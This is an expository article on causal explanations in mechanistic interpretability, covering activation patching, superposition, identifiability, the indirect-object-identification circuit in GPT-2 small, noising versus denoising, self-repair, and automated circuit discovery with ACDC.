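# Causal explanations of neural network behaviour: starting from the known computation graph or searching for latent variables

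## Two starting points for a causal explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs come close to the ones its developers want, but nobody specifies what each weight is for. A trained language model can therefore translate a sentence or refuse a dangerous request without its developers being able to explain how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behaviour by studying the numbers inside the network. They mostly give causal explanations, in which they identify an internal quantity and claim that changing it would change the behaviour.

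Researchers look for these causes from two starting points. Some begin with the parts of the network that its designers defined and ask which of them produce the behaviour. Others doubt that these parts are the right units of explanation and think researchers must first find the quantities that matter, which may be spread across many parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026), a survey of the field, sorts studies by the kind of unit each treats as a cause. It counts the choice of unit among the field's most important open questions.

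### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

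The computation runs through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each containing an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and multiplies the result by its own matrix. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the list back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

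Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. If z stands for the stream at one position, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, then layer *l* computes

z(*l*) = z(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing; each layer takes input from it and adds output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the network converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

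### The computation graph as a causal model

A network's computation graph consists of its parts and the connections that carry values between them. Parts defined by the architecture, such as attention heads, MLP layers and neurons, are called components. Anyone with the code and weights knows this graph exactly, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) proposes using it directly as a causal graph.

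The formal object here is a structural causal model. It contains variables whose values come from outside, variables whose values the model computes, a function for each computed variable, and a probability distribution over the outside values. A neural network fits this definition directly, since its input comes from outside and each activation has its own function. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the example H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, and Y is the output. The functions are deterministic, so the input determines every other value.

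An epidemiologist has to infer causal structure from data. McGrath and colleagues point out that the difficulties are almost reversed for neural networks. Researchers know the causal model down to single parameters, can observe every variable at once and can run as many experiments as they like, but the variables have no predefined meanings, and even the right unit of analysis is unclear. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers in their own experiments and granted that layers are probably too coarse.

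An intervention sets an internal value and lets the rest of the network run. In the notation of causal inference, do(H₁ = h) means that the constant h replaces the function f₁. This removes the arrows into H₁, and the network computes everything downstream as usual from the new value. The inserted value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the same component's value on a different input. The last option is called activation patching. Mueller and colleagues warn that these different experiments identify different components.

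A toy network shows why researchers intervene on activations instead of only recording them. Let the input x be 0 or 1, let two neurons copy it, so that a = x and b = x, and let the output be y = 2a. Both neurons predict y perfectly on any set of inputs, but only a affects it. When x is 1, setting b to 0 leaves the output at 2, while setting a to 0 changes the output to 0. Recordings can't reveal this difference, because both neurons copy the input and so always have the same value. The same problem can arise in real models with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

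Interventions can mislead too. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A weak effect after an intervention is therefore poor evidence that the component was inactive in the intact network. Even the largest possible effect can explain nothing about the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues note that if one replaces the full output of a layer with its output from another input, the network gives the other input's answer, because everything has to pass through the layer.

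### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop the theory of causal models, sorts causal questions into three rungs. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer questions on the next. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each rung with a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

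On the lowest rung, association, a researcher labels a set of prompts by whether the model refused and tests whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the network may compute it elsewhere. On the next rung, intervention, the researcher replaces the activation at that layer and checks whether the rate of refusal changes. A change shows that the layer matters under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). On the top rung, counterfactuals, the researcher takes a single case in which the model complied with a harmful prompt and asks what change in its activations would have made it refuse.

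Counterfactual claims, the top rung, can't be tested directly for people and societies, because nobody can rerun last year with one thing changed. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, and the output answers the counterfactual question for that run. Even so, Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of the reason is plausibly that interesting counterfactuals refer to concepts. For example, to test whether a model would have refused if its activations had marked the request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which change in the activations amounts to marking a request as harmful, and the network's known equations don't contain that information.

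### Known graph or unknown variables

Known-graph methods treat the computation graph as the causal graph and intervene on its components, or on single connections between them, as path patching does. Since the graph is already known, these methods must find which few of its many parts matter for a behaviour and what those parts do. Latent-variable methods search the activations for causal variables that the architecture does not specify. They must find these variables before they can study how one affects another.

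Xiangchen Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, distinguishes the two approaches by what each can take as given. He likens mechanistic interpretability to "causal discovery with a known mechanism class", since the transformer's graph is already known. Causal representation learning studies when hidden causal variables can be recovered from data that mix them, and Song calls it "mechanism discovery with an unknown variable class". In his view, both aim for an explanation that correctly predicts what an intervention will do.

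Mueller and colleagues compare the advantages and drawbacks of each kind of unit. Attention heads are part of the model's computation by construction, and researchers can list them all and test each one. But a head's output is a vector with many entries, so a researcher may know that the head matters without knowing what it contributes. Sets of neurons are more expressive, but *n* neurons have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. Directions that cut across neurons are often easier to interpret and allow more precise control. But there are infinitely many, and finding one usually means training an extra component on the activations. That component can pick up structure that the original network does not use.

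*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) draws a related but slightly different distinction. It separates studies that break a network into pieces and look for the role of each piece from studies that start with a concept and look for the piece that represents it. Features learned from activations without labels belong in the first group, because the researcher names no concept in advance. They are still latent variables, because the architecture does not identify them.

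Many studies mix the two approaches. A common method is to learn features from the activations, then intervene on them as if they were components to trace how they affect one another through the known graph. Song's follow-up, *Understanding Language Models 2* (2026), recommends learning the features first, then checking that a second training run finds the same ones, estimating the causal relations among them, and finally testing those relations by intervention.

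### Why a component may be the wrong variable

The main reason to search for latent variables is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that observed this in both artificial and biological networks, and report that attention heads can also be polysemantic. If one neuron is active for both French text and mentions of dogs, setting it to zero disturbs the processing of both, and an arrow from that neuron to the output does not represent a single cause.

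The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction or subspace of activation space treated as a single variable. There is reason to expect this in the residual stream, at least. Elhage and colleagues observe that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the stream carries information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

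It is less obvious how two variables can share one number without ruining each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take two independent features, each either 0 or 1, and store only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, a negative h means that the second is. This goes wrong only when both are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. If each feature occurs on a fraction *p* of inputs, the share of each feature's variance that this decoder recovers is

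R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At *p* = 0.01, that is about 0.99. The best linear decoder never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are. So the scheme works well as long as features are sparse, meaning seldom active, and whatever uses the number applies a nonlinear step. A linear probe can also score badly on a feature that is present.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate the representation by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions remain orthogonal, no information is lost, and there are no more features than dimensions. They also discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with more than enough neurons to represent each feature separately, where random initialization can still place several features on the same neuron and training then keeps them there.

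Recent evidence also suggests that neurons are better causal units than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They kept a small set of MLP neurons, replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the neuron activations are projected back to the residual stream's dimension, and circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger. Agreement in template sentences is an easy behaviour, and a small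 set of neurons can control it without each neuron having one clear meaning. Still, the result makes it hard to rule out the network's own components as causal units before testing them.

### When several explanations fit

Identifiability concerns whether two equally careful researchers, searching the same data for hidden variables, would find the same ones. An answer is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely or narrow it to a stated set of alternatives. Explanations that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence form an equivalence class.

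Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Say that on some input their activations are 3 and 1, which makes the activation vector (3, 1). The obvious description uses the neurons as axes: 3 units along the first and 1 along the second. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). In the new axes the same activation has coordinates (2.83, −1.41). To rebuild it, multiply each axis by its coordinate and add:

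2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + (−1.41) × (−0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, apart from rounding in the printed decimals. Descriptions at every other angle do too, and the same is true for all other activations. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't distinguish between these descriptions, so the equivalence class of a method that uses only this criterion contains one description for every possible angle.

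The choice of axes matters for causal claims. Removing the first variable changes (3, 1) to (0, 1) if the variables are the original axes, but to (1, −1), in the original coordinates, if they are the turned axes. These two interventions may well have different effects on the output, even though the two descriptions agree on all the recorded data.

The network's behaviour does not determine which axes to use for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The choice of axes does matter for MLP neurons, because many networks apply a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero. This function leaves the point (3, 1) unchanged. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (2.83, −1.41), which the function would change to (2.83, 0), or (2,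 2) on the original axes. The architecture therefore singles out the neurons' own axes. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why their circuits were so much smaller on neurons than on MLP outputs.

In other cases, researchers have to make an assumption to choose a coordinate system. They usually assume sparsity, which Song describes as the constraint that lets them prefer one coordinate system over infinitely many rotated ones. Suppose most activations look like (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 0), and (3, 1) appears only occasionally. The original axes then describe most activations with a single nonzero number, while axes rotated by 45 degrees nearly always need two. This argument requires many activations. For (3, 1) alone, the sparsest description uses an axis that runs through the point, which gives it coordinates (3.16, 0), and this is the wrong answer if the neurons were the true variables.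 Even with many activations, sparsity doesn't determine the order, signs or units of the variables, but most researchers accept this ambiguity.

Sparse autoencoders apply the assumption to real activations, and identifiability theorems state the conditions under which this or another assumption is enough to identify the latent variables. Joshi and colleagues caution that features can be sparse and easy to interpret without being unique. They also stress that an equivalence class depends on which tests are available. Their example is two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

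## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: tracing a behaviour through known components

Researchers who start from the computation graph take their candidate variables from the architecture, so they don't have to choose axes. The founding example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It traced one behaviour of the model from the output back towards the input, head by head. The study assigned roles to individual heads precisely enough for others to check them, and in 2026 three teams measured the same heads again. They disagree mostly about what a head's measured effect means.

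### The task and its measure

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects and varying which name came first.

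The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly this difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The model ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than these two names.

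The measure used limits what the explanation covers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference partly because it ignores any component that raises both names equally. A circuit found this way explains why the model outputs Mary rather than John, but not why it outputs a name at all.

### Corrupted prompts and activation patching

Activation patching needs a second prompt. Wang and colleagues filled the three name slots with different, unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so the rule no longer determines an answer. To patch one head, a researcher runs the model on this corrupted prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the model on the original (clean) prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. The later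 layers recompute, and the researcher measures the new logit difference, still between Mary and John. Repeating this for all 144 heads gives a score for each.

Patching can only detect components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the names throughout, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer changes, but the repeated name is still the second name in the first clause. A head that carries only the position of the repeated name therefore has the same output on both prompts, and patching it has no effect. If the corrupted prompt instead uses three unrelated names, the head's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using small differences between prompts to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of differences to check a finished circuit.

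### Tracing the circuit backwards

Patching a head shows its total influence but not the route that influence takes. The head may act on the output directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the routes. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver, which can be an input to a later head or the final residual stream:

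1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Start a new run on the clean prompt, with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value.
3. Let the MLPs recompute, so that the sender's change can reach the receiver through them but not through another head.
4. Store the value that the receiver takes in this run.
5. Run the clean prompt once more, set only the receiver to the stored value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

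Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to the correct name, giving its position an average weight of 0.59. To test whether each head copies what it attends to, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's matrices and converted the result into token scores. For these three heads, which they called name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

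Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary. A head's attention weights come from comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. They therefore used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Two further rounds of path patching led back to heads in the early layers that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

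| Role | Heads | What they do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry information about the repeated name to the last position, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
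| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John", which the induction heads depend on |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the output directly once the name movers are gone |

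This account omits the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to later work.

### What a head's output stands for

Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads matter but did not show what information they write. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads' output carries both which name was repeated and where it first occurred. They tested this by building prompts that changed only one of these, then patching in the four heads' outputs from those prompts.

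If the patched output came from a prompt with random names in the same arrangement, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the position alone supported most of the behaviour. With the position inverted and the name kept, it fell to −0.99. With both inverted it fell to −3.16, and the model preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary. A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

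where each variable is 1 if the information matches the original prompt and −1 if it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The fit misses by 7% of the original logit difference on average.

The computation graph does not distinguish these two variables. Both are carried in the output of the same four heads, and the researchers had to think of them before they could test them. The founding study of the known-graph approach therefore already included a small search for latent variables. That search was incomplete, because Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads represent position. The representation seems to be relative, since patching in outputs from prompts with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57.

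### Testing the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the corrupted prompts, computed separately for each template. The average keeps what is constant, such as the template's grammar, and removes what varies, such as the names. They preferred this to setting outputs to zero, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. The first test, faithfulness, compares F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, with F(M), the average logit difference of the full model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

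Faithfulness alone is weak evidence. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still agree:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

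In the imaginary model, removing the circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works. For the IOI circuit, the scores were small when K was a random set of heads or all the heads with one role. But when an algorithm chose K head by head to maximize the score, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it chose mixed heads from several roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

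The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference once some set of other heads, chosen for that head, had been removed. This threshold is low, and it shows that some heads contribute very little.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. It did much worse on completeness when K was a random set of heads or all the heads in one role. Its small gap probably comes partly from leaving out the negative heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher can seem to recover all of a model's performance by finding half of the helpful components and leaving out the harmful ones.

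The circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model depends on detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, the correct answer, before the final part of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model scored the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that a person could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

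### Noising and denoising measure different things

So far, patching has meant putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which researchers call noising. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt and the researcher restores one activation to its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Many researchers had treated either result as a measure of the component's causal importance.

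In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two differ. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M the activation of the chosen component. Y(a) is the logit difference on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component set to its corrupted value. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

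PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

while noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves an interaction term,

INT = Y(a) + Y(a′) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)),

so that NIE = PIE + INT.

INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect (NIE), defined it with the rest of the system at its baseline, which here is the corrupted prompt. Pearl's NIE is therefore what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. They follow a later convention because noising is now the more common method.

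Two logic gates show how much the measures can differ. Suppose the output depends on component M and one other route B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if either M or B is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| Gate | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
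| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M can score zero even when it is relevant. Noising M in the OR gate gives a score of zero because B is enough to keep the output at 1, and denoising M in the AND gate does the same because the output stays at 0 while B is still 0.

The known graph has an advantage here because each of the four values of Y takes one run, and anyone with the weights and the prompts will get the same numbers. Once the prompts, the inserted value and the output measure are fixed, the effect of the intervention is a fact about the network, though people can still disagree about which intervention to choose.

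### The IOI heads measured both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The results depend substantially on the direction of patching, as the averages for five of the heads show.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
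| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but corrupting it (noising) has only the twelfth largest effect. Noising also makes L9H6 look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model, although it copies the right answer. Path patching experiments in 2022 showed that L9H6 was strongly helpful. These results are compatible because path patching to the output holds the other heads fixed, whereas ordinary noising lets them change, and their changes more than make up for the loss of L9H6.

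Denoising, in turn, misses heads that noising finds. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads among the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 there, in nineteenth place. This is largely because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for these heads to detect and normally contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring a head that marks the position of a repetition can't raise the logit for "Mary" much if there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

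The two rankings of the heads agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.509 (1 would mean identical rankings). In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the correlation falls to 0.15 on the same task. A researcher who keeps the top-scoring heads would get quite different circuits from the two measures. There is also a lot of variation between prompts that the averages don't show. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

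### When the interaction vanishes

INT is zero if the component has the same value on both prompts, or if everything that bypasses it does. It is also zero if the effects of the component and of the bypass simply add up. With Y = M + B, restoring M raises the output by the same amount whatever B is. With Y = M × B, the interaction works out as

INT = (change in M) × (change in B),

so it grows with both changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for transformers, in which INT is the product of the two changes and the average curvature of the function that the rest of the network computes between them. A straight-line function has no curvature and so no interaction, however far apart the prompts are.

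This explains why similar prompts make the problem nearly disappear. Corrupting IOI prompts by swapping the two names raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.509 to 0.919. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. But more similar prompts also test less of the mechanism, so the rankings can match closely and still miss parts of it. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell out of noising's top 26, including L5H5, which noising ranks second when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names.

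The result also casts doubt on a common way of checking circuit-finding methods. Researchers often test them on small transformers that the program Tracr has compiled from known algorithms, because they then know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method can therefore pass these tests and still fail on a trained network, where interactions are large.

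### Groups of heads

Scores for single heads don't predict the effect of changing several heads at once. Using the same corrupted prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, while patching all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Patching all the heads had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

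The reason is that the 118 heads outside the circuit change sides. While the circuit is intact, patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is corrupted, patching them *raises* it by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects plus an interaction between the groups:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68,

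with a small discrepancy from rounding. A single number for "the contribution of the other heads" would have to specify the state of the circuit.

The known graph makes any one of these experiments easy, but the 26 circuit heads alone have about 67 million non-empty subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues grouped heads with similar functions and removed whole groups, which meant they needed ideas about what the heads did before they began the search. Later researchers automated much of the search, usually by scoring components or connections one at a time.

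### Backup heads and apparent self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching with those heads knocked out, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours redundancy.

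Of the eight heads labelled backup name movers, four behave much like name movers in the intact model, two copy both names equally, and two mainly attend to "John". Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, even when nothing has been removed from the model. They may be general name-moving heads that do little on IOI prompts, rather than dedicated backups.

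Rushing and Nanda also measured compensation outside IOI, on general text and in several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced by its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many late-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens.

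Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation and needs no backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. Some MLP neurons also contribute by cancelling less of the answer's score once the head's output is gone, an effect McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

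Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the compensating parts don't switch on at all. In their account, a component that seems to take over was already working against the removed one in the intact model, and the ablation merely releases this opposition. They call such a component a counterweight. To test the idea, they replace all-or-nothing removal with a dose λ, which is 1 when the upstream component has its clean value, −1 when it has its value from a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The downstream component's contribution E should then follow a straight line,

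E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the upstream component, and a negative γ marks a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the intact model the component contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it seems harmful. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.5 and seems to have come to the rescue, although its response to the upstream signal never changed. A component that really switched on would stay flat and then rise after some threshold.

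Ahmad and colleagues developed this account on true-or-false questions in four larger models and then tried it on the IOI circuit. They changed L9H6 and L9H9 together and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. Two backup heads, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded. The tenth head, L11H10, followed a curve, which became linear when they also controlled L10H7.

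The case is strong for L10H7 because other experiments support it. Wang and colleagues had already found that the head's effect became positive after they removed the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its NIE rose from −1.25 to +0.27 when they patched all three name movers, a larger change than in any of the eight backup heads. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit therefore comes from a head that no longer suppresses the correct answer.

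The evidence for a straight line is weaker. The held-out doses lay between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had used for the fit, so they show that the response is smooth, but not that it must be straight. On the true-or-false task, a slightly curved line predicted the held-out doses better. Which IOI heads pass the test also depends somewhat on whether the fit includes the clean run. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out that a component with almost no effect in the intact model could switch on after an ablation.

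The backup heads also differ in how they respond when the name movers are patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how this patching changed each head's NIE. L11H2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, as one would expect of a counterweight. L10H2 went from 0.05 to 0.31, which looks more like a backup. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 barely changed even though all three resemble name movers, so heads that do similar work don't necessarily replace one another.

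The best evidence that the backup heads do some of the repair comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response did offset some of the damage. But about 1.7 of the logit difference remained, and much of that could come from other heads, including L10H7. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the response, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

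Gong and colleagues also prove a limit on what testing single heads can reveal. They construct a model with two heads that have the same activation, the same gradient (the output's sensitivity to small changes in the head) and the same zero effect when removed alone. One is irrelevant, and the other becomes important once a third head is removed. No score based on these measurements of the intact model can distinguish them. Their method removes a chosen group first and then ranks the remaining heads by how much their importance grows. With the three name movers as the chosen group, it ranks a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than chance. The method finds the backups for a given group, but a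 researcher still has to know which group to remove.

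## Finding circuits automatically, and how many there are

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, choosing at each step which heads to investigate next. Testing every subset of heads instead would be infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

Automated methods usually work at an even finer level. Each component's input is the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of earlier components. A researcher can replace one term in this sum with its value from the corrupted prompt and leave the others unchanged. Each term is one connection, which most papers call an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. There are too many combinations of connections to test them all,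 so every practical method uses a shortcut.

### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole graph and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, pick one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
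3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the full model. ACDC uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection for good by leaving it corrupted. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the next connection with all earlier removals still in place.

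The best-known early result concerns the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the circuit they had identified.

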